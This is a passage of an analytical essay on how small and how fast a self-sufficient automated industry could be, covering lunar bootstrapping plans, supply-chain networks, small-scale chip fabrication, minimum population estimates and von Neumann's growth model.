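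People's skills were part of the seed too. vtsteam began as a novice, so the necessary training can fit into a book, but its reader must already be able to see when metal is hot enough to pour and feel when two surfaces bind. Holtzapffel expected a worker to judge flatness by the line of light under a straight-edge and the friction felt with the fingers. A robot would need similar sight and touch, or instruments to replace them. Gingery's lathe is good evidence that a workshop can make its first lathe without already having one, but it provides no evidence about making steel bar, motors or bearings from ore.

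### The import bill

A growing industry can import the parts it cannot make, as Gingery's readers do, but its imports grow with it. If a fraction *c* of each new ton of machinery is home-made, growth from a starting mass M₀ to a final mass M requires

imports = (1 − c) × (M − M₀)

At 96% closure, the best figure in the space manufacturing studies, an industry that grows from 100 tons to 1,000,000 tons has to import 4% of the added mass, or about 40,000 tons. This is 400 times the mass of the seed.

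| Closure by mass | Imports for growth from 100 to 1,000,000 tons | Imports as a multiple of the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99,990 tons | 1,000 |
| 96% | 39,996 tons | 400 |
| 99% | 9,999 tons | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tons | 10 |
| 99.99% | 100 tons | 1 |

The need for imports is easy to overlook early on because it starts small. At 96% closure, the first doubling, from 100 tons to 200, takes only 4 tons of imports. The last, from 500,000 tons to 1,000,000, takes 20,000 tons, about half of all the imports used during growth. Imports are still needed after growth stops, because parts wear out. If the imported parts last ten years on average, an industry with 40,000 tons of them needs 4,000 tons a year to stay the same size.

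How much this matters depends on how far the industry has to grow. Gerard O'Neill, the physicist who popularised space colonies, argued in 1990 that carrying self-replication to 100% was not worth the cost. Freitas and Merkle quote his view that space factories should copy only their heavy, repetitive components and import the complex, light ones from Earth. He had in mind a seed of less than 50 tons that doubled seven times. If it were 96% closed, that growth would take about 250 tons of imports, five times the seed's mass. This could well be cheaper than sending a chip factory, so O'Neill's argument is sound for an industry with a planned final size, but not for one that is meant to keep growing.

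Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, put the cost of reaching low Earth orbit at around $10,000 per kilogram. Each kilogram landed near the Moon's poles requires about four in orbit, so landing 40,000 tons at that price would cost $1.6 trillion. They expected launches to become several times cheaper, but that would only delay the problem, since three more doublings of the tonnage would multiply the bill by eight. They concluded that within a few decades even tiny computer chips would become too expensive to send, and that the industry would have to make its own.

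### A lunar industry that starts crude

Metzger and colleagues propose importing electronics while the lunar industry is small and reaching full closure before it becomes large. The first equipment comes from Earth and is advanced, but there is too little of it to make copies of itself. It makes machines from poor lunar alloys, so the second generation is cruder than the first. They want the industry to advance from something like the machinery of the 1700s to that of the 2000s within a few decades. They expect this to be much faster than the original industrial revolution because engineers on Earth already know how to make everything and can send whatever is missing.

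The first set of equipment weighs about 7.7 tons:

- five small excavators
- two chemical plants, one for gases and one for solids such as plastics
- a metals refinery
- a machine that makes solar cells
- eight 3D printers, half of them for large parts
- three humanoid robots for assembly and repair
- a 2-ton power station

The electronics in this set weigh about 390 kilograms, or 5% of the total. Together the printers can make 4 kilograms of parts an hour.

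Later generations take over more of the work from Earth. In the main version of the plan, a new generation appears every two years. Most machines retire after building their successors, but generation 2.5 has a half number because it works alongside generation 2 to widen the range of materials.

| Generation | Control | Materials and equipment | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People on Earth or at a lunar outpost | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines |
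| 2 | People on Earth | The same materials in larger amounts | Finished electronics boxes |
| 2.5 | People on Earth | Adds plastics, rubber and some chemicals | Electronics boxes, alongside crude lunar components |
| 3 | People on Earth, with experiments in autonomy | More chemicals and simple fabrics | 10% of electronics, including all chips |
| 4 | Robots under close supervision | Advanced layered materials and chip-making machines | 5% |
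| 5 | Robots under loose supervision | Large-scale production, including chips and robots | 1% |
| 6 | Nearly autonomous robots | Everything it needs | None |

The robots follow a similar path, arriving complete from Earth at first. From the third generation onwards, lunar industry makes their structural parts, while their cameras, computers, motors and sensors still come from Earth. The third generation also has to make 80 tons of construction equipment, because chip-making needs dust-free buildings. The first lunar chips would have fewer transistors than those from Earth, and the industry would design its machines to suit them.

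Metzger and colleagues model the plan in a spreadsheet that tracks mass, energy and production time, and report two main scenarios. In the slower one, the factories make parts only half the time, which leaves time for experiments and for the robots to catch up with assembly. The industry stays near 100 tons until it reaches closure. This scenario takes about 12 tons of landed equipment over some 20 years and ends with 156 tons of machinery and 60 robots. In the faster scenario, the factories run at full speed from the beginning. This takes 41 tons from Earth, because the larger early generations all need imported electronics, and ends with 40,000 tons of machinery and as many as 100,000 robots. At 150 kilograms each, that many robots would make up more than a third of that mass.

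Importing 3.4 times as much equipment leads to about 250 times as much industry. The difference is mostly timing, and the team estimates that the slower industry is about eight years behind. In both cases, most of the possible growth comes after imports have nearly stopped. An industry that stayed at 96% closure would need 1,600 tons of imports to reach 40,000 tons, compared with 41 tons in the plan. The team also ran versions in which lunar industry never makes chips, or never makes any electronics, and in both the mass launched from Earth grows exponentially.

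The team points out that the slower industry levels off at about the mass of the 1980 NASA seed, and interprets this as agreement on how large a lunar industry must be to take off. The match is weak support for that figure, because the team chose how much to slow the factories down and a different choice would have moved the plateau.

The later paper *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (Metzger, 2016) gives different figures for the faster case, with 42 tons landed and up to 100,000 tons of machinery. The original paper gives 100,000 as the number of robots, so the figure of 100,000 tons may be a mistake.

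### Slower printers, less sun and slower robots

The first of the model's sensitive assumptions is printing speed. The main results assume each printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, but the commercial machines the team looked at made only 0.10 to 0.15. At the assumed speed, with sunlight 70% of the time, the first set of equipment makes about 49 tons of parts in two years. The team assumes second-generation machines must be 2.5 times as heavy because their alloys are poor, so a full crude set weighs around 17 tons, and the first generation could make nearly three sets. At commercial speeds it would make only 10 to 15 tons in two years, which is less than one set. Bootstrapping can still succeed in the model at those speeds, but each generation may have to last as long as ten years, and machines would break down in that time.

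Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the next generation needs those printers too. Even an industry made up only of printers could not copy itself faster than a printer can print its own mass. For a 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time, this takes nearly 4,300 hours, or about six months. (Metzger and colleagues give about three months, which does not follow from these inputs.) They prefer to print moulds and cast most parts in aluminium or iron, which they expect to raise output to a kilogram an hour. Whitworth's plates and Gingery's lathe also began as castings, but a person had to finish them, whereas robots do the grinding and polishing in the lunar plan.

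Sunlight matters a lot because its effects compound with each generation. Solar cells on a high ridge near a pole might supply power 70% of the time, compared with 40% closer to the equator. A generation with power 40% of the time makes 57% as much as one with power 70% of the time, so after five generations the industry would be about 6% as large. In the full model, the change also reduces growth by more than a factor of ten.

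The team also varied how fast the robots work. The standard case allows four robot-weeks to assemble an average machine in the early generations and eight in the last, since later machines are more complicated. If every job takes three times as long, the early industry needs more robots to survive, and since these come from Earth, the launched mass rises to about 83 tons. If every job takes a third as long, the launched mass falls to about 12 tons. Spreading the work over another six to eight years has the same effect as sending more robots, so slower robots need not increase the launched mass.

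These tests cover slow robots but not robots that cannot do the job. This gap matters less for the early generations, because people on Earth control the robots. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to go to the Moon and back, so the operator works in a simulation of the site and the robot copies the operator's movements. Later generations need robots that can work with little supervision. The team relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast that robots would reach the level of a lizard by 2020, a mouse by 2030, a monkey by 2040 and a human by 2050. A lizard-level robot recognises objects by their use, a mouse-level robot learns from success and failure, and a monkey-level robot has a mental model of the world. According to the paper's text, mouse level is enough to finish the bootstrapping, but its table puts the sixth generation at monkey level.

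Moravec predicted that robots would acquire abstract reasoning last, after all the practical skills. Software now handles very abstract problems without first mastering those skills in a robot, so his dates are a poor guide to when a robot will be able to work out why a refinery has stopped.

Repair is probably the plan's weakest point. The first set has only one metals refinery and one machine for making solar cells, so a single breakdown could halt production until a replacement arrives. The model doesn't simulate such failures. It allows for them only by not counting the output of retired machines, and the first generation has no retired machines to fall back on. Metzger acknowledged that the model might be "far too simplistic" if hardware fails with nobody there to fix it, and wrote that robots could not yet diagnose and repair other robots. He also worried that a replacement would fail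 in the same way if nobody had found the cause.

This objection predates the plan. According to Freitas and Merkle, workshops that O'Neill's Space Studies Institute organised from 1978 to 1980 concluded that "the indispensable person in space will be the repairman". Metzger therefore assumed in his cost estimate that the industry would grow up around a crewed outpost. He used the space station's cost per ton to estimate that the industrial hardware would cost $17 billion to $60 billion, but he expected the actual cost to be lower because the hardware would not have to keep anyone alive. He also cited an estimate of $88 billion for an outpost of two to four people.

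Another weakness is that the spreadsheet counts kilograms and hours but not kinds of part. It tests two of the three degrees of closure, whether the industry could make enough machinery and make it fast enough, but assumes the third, that it could make every part. The team entered the shares of electronics made on the Moon (90%, 95%, 99% and then 100%) as targets rather than calculating them. The team replies that a lunar industry that missed these targets could grow more slowly and keep importing. That would limit the cost, but it would also postpone the independence that the plan is meant to achieve. Metzger remarks that Isaac Newton could not have built a smartphone even with detailed instructions, because the necessary supply chain did not exist. The model shows that a small cargo could be enough if each generation of tools can make the next, but it does not test whether they can.

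### Proposals and working machines

Freitas and Merkle quote Chirikjian's design for a lunar factory, which also combines a small seed with outside help. It starts from five to ten tons of equipment: two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. People would direct the construction of the full factory by remote control. The seed's mass is similar to that of the 7.7-ton set, which suggests that designers who accept remote control and imports tend to arrive at seeds of this size, but neither design includes a full parts list.

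*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) replaces continuing imports with a single rocket shipment to an asteroid, carrying a base station, four robots and several thousand circuit boards. The robots make bodies for more robots from local material and fit them with the boards, while simpler equipment uses mechanical programs and eighteenth- or nineteenth-century technology. In the simulation, 3,000 robots and over 23,500 other pieces of equipment build the framework of a space station almost five kilometres across in 12 years. The industry never makes its own circuit boards, so the original stock limits the number of robots and must also cover breakdowns. This approach is reasonable for a single large project, but it does not lead to closure.

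*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) describes a factory in which people stay in charge and the most complicated machinery is imported. The factory doubles its mass and power without making an exact copy of itself, and its crew grows with it. Even with human control and imports, Shubov suggests that designing the system that shapes and assembles parts may take hundreds of thousands of expert-years, or decades of work for 10,000 engineers.

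Builders on Earth can test their machines and buy what they lack. The Multimachine, a concrete-bodied lathe that a mechanic can also convert for drilling and milling, is meant for places where industrial machine tools cost too much. According to Make's *The multimachine 150 12 swing metal lathemilldrill*, a good mechanic can build one from scrap, steel bar and concrete with ordinary hand tools, a drill, cheap measuring devices and a few small welds. The design is based on one from the early twentieth century. The machine's cost depends largely on what "good junk" is available, so, like Gingery's lathe, it relies on scrap from existing industry.

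Open Source Ecology, founded by the physicist Marcin Jakubowski, has a much wider goal. Its Global Village Construction Set is a list of 50 machines that a small community could build and repair for itself, including a tractor, a brick press, an induction furnace, a wind turbine and equipment for extracting aluminium from clay. Jakubowski said in a 2011 talk that the group had prototyped eight. It has since built more but does not appear to have completed the set. Its working machines use bought steel, engines and hydraulic parts. A community that owned all 50 would depend less on suppliers but would still have to buy computer chips.

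Dani Eder, a former Boeing engineer, has proposed a "seed factory" that is closer to the lunar plans, though it remains mostly a design. A starter set of machines makes parts for further machines, and the owners buy whatever is not yet worth making. They can decide what to make next by looking at what they spend most on. This is a sensible way to save money, but it could leave chips until last, because they are cheap to buy as long as someone else runs the factories that make them.

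People have therefore mostly built machines at the easier stages of bootstrapping. A hobbyist with castings, steel bar and a motor can make a lathe, and the lathe can help make a mill. Nobody has used a small set of machines to turn ore into motors and electronics, and then used those products to replace the original machines, on Earth or in space.

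## How small a closed industry could be

In 1981 Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. It is still unknown, because nobody has built a closed industry smaller than the world's. But since 1981 economists have mapped how industries depend on one another, and engineers have made simple chips with far less equipment than an ordinary chip factory needs.

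The minimum depends on how many kinds of plant a closed industry needs and how small a working plant of each kind can be. For illustration, an industry that needed 400 kinds, with the smallest versions averaging 500 tons, would weigh 200,000 tons, as much as 2,000 of the 1980 lunar seeds. Nobody has measured the actual number of kinds or their average minimum weight. Most of the debate has been about the number of kinds, but making every plant a tenth of the weight would reduce the total as much as needing a tenth as many kinds.

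### How closely industries depend on one another

A steelworks needs concrete foundations, a cement works needs steel machinery, and both need copper wire. A closed industry that makes any one of these materials must therefore make the others, and each needs further suppliers. *Measuring the Input Rank in Global Supply Networks* (Rungi, Fattorini and Huremovic, 2020) gives the example of Audi, which buys from 1,535 direct suppliers in 45 countries. One of these, Garrett Motion, also sells to two of Audi's other suppliers, so its parts reach Audi by at least three routes.

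Rungi and colleagues also mapped the United States economy of 2002 as a network of 425 industries, with a link wherever one industry buys from another. The network has 51,768 links, about 29% of those possible. Getting from one industry to another takes 1.7 links on average, and no group of industries stands apart from the rest.

Data on individual firms show a similar pattern. *Large-scale structure of a nation-wide production network* (2008) covers about a million Japanese firms and finds 99% of them in a single connected network, in which two firms are on average 4.59 links apart. According to *Hierarchical communities in the walnut structure of the Japanese production network* (2018), half of all firms lie in a core where every firm supplies every other, directly or through intermediaries.

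This is the best evidence for a large minimum, but it is weaker than it looks because the number of steps between two products depends on how finely one divides the economy. Merging thousands of firms into one industry pools all their suppliers, which probably explains much of the difference between 4.59 links in Japan and 1.7 in the United States. With only ten broad sectors, almost everything would be one step from everything else.

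A link also records a purchase, which the buyer may not have needed. A steelworks that buys advertising has a link to the advertising industry but could make steel without it. And the Japanese core contains many firms that make the same things, so a closed industry could leave most of them out. The networks are good evidence that a closed industry would need many kinds of plant, but they contain no information about how small each plant could be.

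### A graph or a pipeline

In an online exchange in January 2026, a manufacturing engineer and a critic argued over whether part of the economy could break away and grow by itself. The engineer was attacking a common rule for the effect of automation. If machines take over a fraction *x* of all work and people still have to do the rest, the rule gives

maximum growth in output = 1 / (1 − x)

If 90% of the work were automated, the same number of people could support at most ten times as much output, because the remaining 10% would then take up all their time.

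The engineer objected that this treats the economy as a pipeline, in which everything has to pass through every stage, when it is really a web of processes that each need only certain inputs. For example, ten times as much mining does not require ten times as many lawyers. If machines took over mining, metalworking and making the equipment for both, those industries could grow together while the rest of the economy stayed the same size. At first, they would buy chips and a few other things from outside.

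The critic accepted that the economy is a graph, but thought it was connected densely enough for the pipeline to be a fair approximation. Almost everything is within about three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire. A self-contained industry in the Australian outback would have to make nearly all such staples, at prices comparable to those elsewhere. The critic concluded that such an industry would need to be at least as big as a large country's economy.

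The engineer conceded that a core would be very big and hard to separate, and that the 1/(1 − x) limit would hold at first. But the engineer expected a stripped-down core of machine tools, wire, sheet metal, motors and similar goods to be far smaller than today's manufacturing, and thought AI could run it without workers if it could reliably build and tune automated machinery. The critic pointed out that Tesla's robots had struggled with floppy materials such as cloth, but expected better robotics to solve this.

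The two sides therefore disagree about how much of the present economy a core would have to reproduce. The critic's answer depends on the condition about prices. An industry that can trade will keep buying steel as long as other people's steel is cheaper, so it stays dependent until it can match their prices, which may well require operating at the scale of a country. An industry with no suppliers has no prices to match, so it only has to replace its equipment faster than the equipment wears out.

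Suppose a closed industry's equipment lasts ten years and the industry can make its own mass of new equipment in one year. It could still grow if production became five times slower, because it would make 20% of its mass each year and lose 10%. The critic is probably right about an industry that leaves the market by choice, but the argument does not establish a minimum size for one that has been cut off.

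Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, raised the same problem, saying it was hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from everything else. Cotra expected general-purpose robots to take over the many small tasks further up the supply chain. Those robots would remove the need for workers, but the industry would still need the plants. Lee added that the work is spread out, since a mine in Chile needs someone on site. A core that used only common ores could be more compact.

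### What a core could leave out

An industry that only had to maintain itself could leave out much of today's output, such as clothes and restaurant meals, which machines don't need. *The AI industrial explosion*, a 2026 analysis of automated growth, notes that the United States has too many services and consumer goods, relative to mining and heavy manufacturing, for the fastest possible growth.

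Dropping a product does not always remove the need for its suppliers, though. Rungi and colleagues found carmaking near the edge of the American network, because cars go mostly to consumers, and services such as wholesale trade and research near the centre, because so many industries buy them. A core without cars would still need to make steel, move goods and solve technical problems. But software might do most of the work in services like wholesale trade and research, so they may add less machinery than their central position suggests.

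Substitution can shorten the list further. Manufacturers choose methods that minimise cost at large scale, and often use a specialised material where a common one would work, though less well. For example, *The AI industrial explosion* puts motors wound with aluminium at about 1.3 times the size and weight of equivalent copper ones. An industry that accepted larger, heavier motors could use much less copper. The engineer in the January exchange suggested replacing flexible wiring, which robots handle badly, with rigid conductors stamped from metal. Another suggestion was to form insulating foam inside the cavity it has to fill, as refrigerator makers do, so that robots don't have to fit soft sheets.

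Such choices make machines heavier and slower to copy. In the lunar plan of Metzger and colleagues, crude alloys made the second generation of machines 2.5 times as heavy. The five-fold margin in the example above would cover one such penalty, but not two multiplied together. A designer can therefore accept wasteful methods in many places, but not at every step of a long chain.

Minimum plant sizes also depend partly on money. *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng's essay on AI's dependence on chip factories, argues that a chip factory needs to run at about 70% of capacity to break even, and that firms close factories that stay below 50 to 60%. A supplier that makes light-sensitive coatings for many industries may likewise shut down a product line if all but one of them stop buying. These limits apply to companies that must cover their costs. A closed industry could run a plant for one week a year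 if it had the resources to build and repair a plant it used so little.

However, idle plants still have mass, and an industry with hundreds of them would spend much of its effort copying equipment it seldom used. A few versatile machines would be better, as in the 1980 lunar design. The main limit on this approach is products that need their own specialised equipment, and chips are the extreme case.

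### How a factory makes a chip

Chip-making begins with quartz. A furnace heats it with carbon to produce silicon that is about 99% pure. A chemical plant converts this silicon into a volatile compound, distils it, and turns it back into silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. Another machine melts the pure silicon and slowly pulls out a single large crystal. Saws then cut the crystal into thin discs called wafers.

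The factory then builds the circuit on the wafer in layers. For a typical layer, the machines:

1. grow or deposit a thin film on the wafer
2. coat it with resist, a material that changes when light hits it
3. shine light through a patterned mask onto the resist
4. wash away the parts of the resist that the light has changed
5. etch the film wherever it is now bare, or fire in atoms that change how well the silicon conducts
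6. strip off the remaining resist

An advanced chip takes dozens of these rounds, and each new pattern has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). After the last round, the factory tests the chips, cuts the wafer apart and packages the ones that work.

The third step limits how small the pattern can be, because long-wavelength light blurs fine detail. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. To produce it, a machine releases 50,000 droplets of tin a second and hits each one twice with a laser, turning the tin into plasma that emits the light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. According to dnhkng, each machine costs $180 million to $380 million, and ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers. The factory around the machines costs $20 billion to $40 billion, takes three to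 five years to build, and uses 2 to 10 million gallons of extremely pure water a day.

dnhkng concludes that even a superintelligent AI would depend on this supply chain for at least 10 to 20 years. The figures, many of them second-hand, are a reasonable description of how companies make the best chips in huge quantities. But a closed industry needs neither the best chips nor huge quantities, so they do not establish the least equipment that could make a useful chip.

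A closed industry could avoid the need for EUV more easily than the need for purity. Older lithography machines use neon in their lasers, so a factory that gave up EUV for those machines would need more of it. According to dnhkng, Ukraine supplied about half the world's semiconductor-grade neon before 2022. Air contains only about 18 parts per million of neon, so a closed industry would have to run an air-separation plant to collect it or use a different light source. Contamination is a problem for older chips too, although their larger transistors tolerate bigger specks of dust.

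One reader of *The AI industrial explosion* thought that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips could be the main obstacle to doubling the rest of an automated economy. The author replied that chip-making is a small part of the equipment the economy needs and that building more capacity can make up for long delays, but admitted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the model's larger sectors. The reply is convincing for an economy that already has chip factories, but it doesn't apply to an industry that would first have to build one.

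### Tons of equipment for ounces of chips

Freitas and Merkle express the difficulty of making chips as a ratio of equipment mass to product mass. They suppose that a chip-making machine weighs several tons and contains a few ounces of chips, for a ratio of about 35,000. Friedman, whom they quote, concluded that chip-making is a poor choice for the early stages of self-replication, and that this puts microelectronics at the top of "everyone's list of 'vitamin parts'".

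They also calculate that the machine, making one chip a minute, would take 24 days to make its own mass in chips. This seems to be a mistake, because the roughly 35,000 chips it would make in that time would have to weigh 100 grams each to match its 3.5 tons. If a chip weighs one gram, the machine would need nearly seven years.

Neither figure matters much for copying the machine. A copy needs only 100 grams of chips, which the machine can make in less than two hours. The rest of the industry has to supply the other 3.5 tons of pumps, lenses, valves and precise stages for moving wafers. An industry with a high ratio can therefore still grow fast, but it has to build a lot of equipment before it can make its first chip.

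The ratio also helps determine when making chips becomes better than bringing them. The 1980 lunar design allowed 7 tons for an electronics plant. If each 100-ton copy of the factory needed 10 kilograms of chips, 7 tons of chips would supply 700 copies. Judged by weight alone, bringing chips is better than bringing the plant until the industry has doubled nine or ten times. It would remain better for longer if the plant weighed more than 7 tons, which seems likely given the gaps in its design.

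### Could simpler chips run capable AI?

A factory can make powerful chips without EUV. Nvidia's V100, a 2017 AI chip, came from factories that used the previous generation of lithography, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on V100s. dnhkng's claim that every advanced chip depends on EUV is therefore true only of more recent designs.

How far back in technology a closed industry could go depends on how much computing its AI needs. *The AI industrial explosion* uses an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that one petaflop per second (a million billion calculations a second) is plausibly enough to match a human brain. The plausible range runs from a hundredth of that figure to 100 times it. The table shows how many of each of three chips would be needed to reach the central figure, assuming they all run at full speed.

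| Chip | Year | Process | Calculations per second | Chips for one petaflop | Power | Silicon area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 125 trillion | 8 | 2.4 kW | 65 cm² |
| Nvidia GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | 90 nm | 346 billion | 2,900 | 450 kW | 1.4 m² |
| Intel Pentium | 1993 | 800 nm | 66 million | 15 million | 240 MW | 4,500 m² |

With 2006 technology, one brain's worth of computing takes about a quarter of the 1.7 megawatts that the 1980 lunar factory would use, a heavy but perhaps bearable load for a small industry. With 1993 technology, it takes as much power as 140 such factories. If the brain needs only a hundredth of the central figure for computing, the power falls to 4.5 kilowatts for the 2006 chips and 2.4 megawatts for the 1993 Pentiums.

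The comparison somewhat understates what old factories could do, because the Pentium was a general-purpose processor. A chip from the same factory that did only the simple, low-precision arithmetic of AI models could do much more computation in the same area. However, the table leaves out memory and the links between chips. A 100-gigabyte model would fill about 50,000 of the best memory chips of 1993, and keeping millions of processors supplied with data would be difficult.

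The motors, valves and sensors in a closed industry need large numbers of simple controllers, which don't have to run a human-level AI and which old factories made well. The industry could make these controllers itself and reserve a small stock of powerful chips for planning and diagnosis.

### Writing chips with electrons

A beam of electrons can draw a pattern directly onto the resist, with finer detail than EUV and no mask. The machine resembles an electron microscope and is much easier to build than an EUV machine. Chip companies use these beams to make masks, but seldom to make chips, because drawing a pattern is much slower than exposing it all at once.

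The drawing time depends on how much electric charge the resist needs and how much the beam delivers:

time = charge per area × area / current

Suppose the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the beam carries 10 nanoamps, and the pattern covers half the surface. One square centimetre then takes 5,000 seconds to expose, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer takes 41 days for a single layer. An EUV machine exposes about 180 wafers an hour, so matching that rate would take about 180,000 beams.

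Slowness is a much smaller obstacle for a seed than for a business, because a small industry does not need to match a commercial factory. No company would buy 180,000 machines to do the work of one. If 20 layers of a chip needed the beam and ordinary light could do the rest, one beam would finish about 315 square centimetres of chips a year. At the V100's level of performance, each year's chips would provide nearly five petaflops, or five brains' worth by the central estimate.

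The main obstacle is that the beam replaces only the exposure step. The industry would still need to deposit films, etch them and line up the layers with the accuracy that such small transistors demand. Defects would also be a serious problem. If they fall at random, with D defects per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that have none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

At one defect per square centimetre, 37% of one-square-centimetre chips work, but only about 0.03% of chips the size of the V100, which covers eight square centimetres. A crude factory would have to make small chips and connect many of them.

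### Chip-making on a small scale

Japanese researchers have gone furthest in shrinking a chip factory. Their minimal fab, which began at the national research institute AIST, processes wafers about half an inch across, one at a time. Each machine is roughly 30 centimetres wide and does one job. Sealed containers carry the wafers between machines, so the factory needs no clean room; only the insides of the containers and machines have to be clean. A projector draws the circuit pattern on each wafer without a mask. A full line is meant to cost about a thousandth as much as a large chip factory.

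The system is designed to process about one wafer a minute at each step. If a line had a machine for every step and never stopped, it would finish about 526,000 wafers a year, with a combined area of 65 square metres. The chips' features are around a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, similar to the Pentium's. At the Pentium's performance per area, one line would need almost 70 years to make one petaflop's worth of chips, or about eight months to make a hundredth of that. A better circuit design would shorten both times.

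A minimal fab could thus plausibly make the controllers for a closed industry, but it is poorly suited to making chips for AI. It is also further from closure than one might expect from its small size, because it buys wafers, resists and gases from the ordinary supply chain, and its machines contain chips, lasers and vacuum pumps that it does not make.

In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, worked on an even smaller scale, making chips with 100 transistors each in his parents' garage. Their features were about 10 micrometres across, the same size as those on Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors and came out in 1971. Zeloof showed that a skilled person can carry out the main steps of chipmaking with second-hand equipment and ordinary laboratory chemicals. But he bought wafers that already had some of the layers on them, and his electron microscope came from an industry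 that had far better chips than his.

Both projects shrink the final part of chip-making but not the chemical plants that supply it. A complete design would have to shrink the whole chain from quartz to finished chip, and nobody appears to have published one.

### Living off existing stock

An industry that starts among the remains of another can put off making chips. If no other buyers are left, it can take chips from existing computers, cars and data centres for free. Participants in several online discussions have argued that a few robots with solar panels could rely on these chips for decades while they rebuilt a supply chain. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, and careful owners could keep chips cool and free of dust.

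Sceptics replied that robots built from scrap would be less reliable than the ones that built them, and that the originals would wear out before anyone could make new chips. The imaginary workshop had the same problem, since it had to finish a chip line before its arm failed. A larger stock helps by providing spare arms as well as spare chips.

If 5% of the chips in the stock fail each year, half are left after 13.5 years and 21% after 30. At 10% a year, half are gone in under seven years and 4% remain after 30. Growth uses up the stock too, since every new robot needs chips. An industry that doubled every two years would run through a stock 1,000 times its initial needs in about 20 years, even if no chips failed. So existing stock can make the starting toolkit much smaller, but the industry must learn to make chips before the stock runs out.

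### How many people an isolated society needs

Another way to estimate the minimum is to ask how many people could maintain a technical society by themselves. The answers range from about a hundred to a billion.

Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes an estimate by the science fiction writer Charles Stross of 100 million to one billion people. The upper figure is roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. He based the lower figure on the number of specialists required. Civil aviation alone might need half a million people. Even a field with only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year, so it also needs teachers and extra trainees to allow for dropouts.

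Quiggin (2025) argues from history in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*. The rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needed in the late twentieth century, and their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980. Quiggin also makes a rough estimate of 600 million people for the United States, counting 400 million residents, 100 million people abroad who make its imports, and another 100 million to supply those workers. The actual US population is nearer 340 million, which would make the total somewhat lower.

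Quiggin rightly describes the OECD figure as an upper bound. The OECD's population was large enough to maintain modern industry, but a smaller one might have been too. The OECD also bought raw materials from poorer countries. Quiggin considers this a minor exception because few workers produced them, but it matters a great deal for closure, since an industry stops without oil or ore, even if few workers are needed to supply them.

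A mathematical model of survival on Mars gives a minimum of just 110 people. It compares the hours of work that a settlement needs with the hours its members have. After sleep, meals, hygiene and an allowance for the young and old, about 31% of everyone's time is available for work. Each task would take a lone settler a certain number of hours a year. In a group of *n* people, the hours per person are

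hours for one person alone / n^α

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well people can share the task. The model sets α at 0.7 for making oxygen, because one plant can serve everyone. With 100 people, each has to do only a 25th of the work that a lone settler would. For building homes α is 0.3, so each still has to do a quarter. The minimum population is the smallest *n* for which the total fits into the available time.

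The result is very sensitive to these guesses. If every task had an α of 0.5, doubling the work would quadruple the minimum, from 110 people to 440, and with an α of 0.3 it would multiply the minimum by ten.

Most of the gap between 110 people and 100 million comes from what each society has to make. The Martians start with a finished base, live without computers or robots, and make iron, glass, ceramics, clothes, simple vehicles and solar cells. Stross was asking about a society that keeps its airliners and chip factories.

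The two estimates also treat skill differently. In the Mars model, a small group can do any task given enough hours, so one person could in principle make solar cells very slowly. Stross assumed that each speciality needs its own pool of experts. If 40% of his 100 million people work and the average speciality has 500 of them, there is room for 80,000 specialities. Among 110 settlers, each adult would have to master several trades. The Mars model leaves out the variety of skills needed, much as the lunar spreadsheet tracked mass but left out the variety of parts, so 110 is probably far too low even for the simple industry it describes.

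Neither figure translates directly into a number of machines. In the Mars model, social activities such as raising children, health care and culture take up half of the work in a settlement of 110 people, and robots would need none of them. Stross's training pools exist because people retire and take their skills with them, whereas a skill stored as software can be copied to every robot that has a suitable body. But a robot can do only one job at a time, and every plant still has to be built. The number of machines needed for an industry without people would therefore depend much more on the number and size of its plants than on the number of specialities.

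## How fast a closed industry can grow

An industry with every kind of plant it needs will still shrink if its equipment wears out faster than it can make replacements, like the factory that made too few ball bearings. It grows only by what it makes beyond those replacements. An industry whose fastest sustainable growth rate is below zero therefore lacks throughput closure, however many kinds of part it can make.

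### Von Neumann's growth model

In the 1930s, before he worked on self-copying machines, von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which all the stocks in a closed economy can grow together. His model economy makes goods out of other goods and reinvests all of them. He assumed that half the equipment makes half the output.

Suppose an industry has only two goods, machines and power plants. Making one machine a year ties up 0.5 machines and 0.3 power plants, meaning that this equipment is busy all year but is still there at the end. Making one plant a year ties up 0.6 machines and 0.2 plants. An industry that makes *m* machines and *p* plants a year therefore needs

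machines = 0.5m + 0.6p

plants = 0.3m + 0.2p

For both stocks to grow at the same rate, each must be the same multiple, λ, of its yearly output:

0.5m + 0.6p = λm

0.3m + 0.2p = λp

Mathematicians call λ an eigenvalue. Eliminating *m* and *p* leaves λ² − 0.7λ − 0.08 = 0, whose solutions are 0.8 and −0.1. Only 0.8 allows positive amounts of both goods, and it requires two machines for every plant.

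The industry's equipment then equals 0.8 years of output, so each year it makes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times its own equipment. For example, 200 machines and 100 plants can make 250 machines and 125 plants a year. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, 50 of the new machines and 25 of the new plants replace it. The remaining 200 machines and 100 plants expand the industry, which grows at a rate of 1.0 a year.

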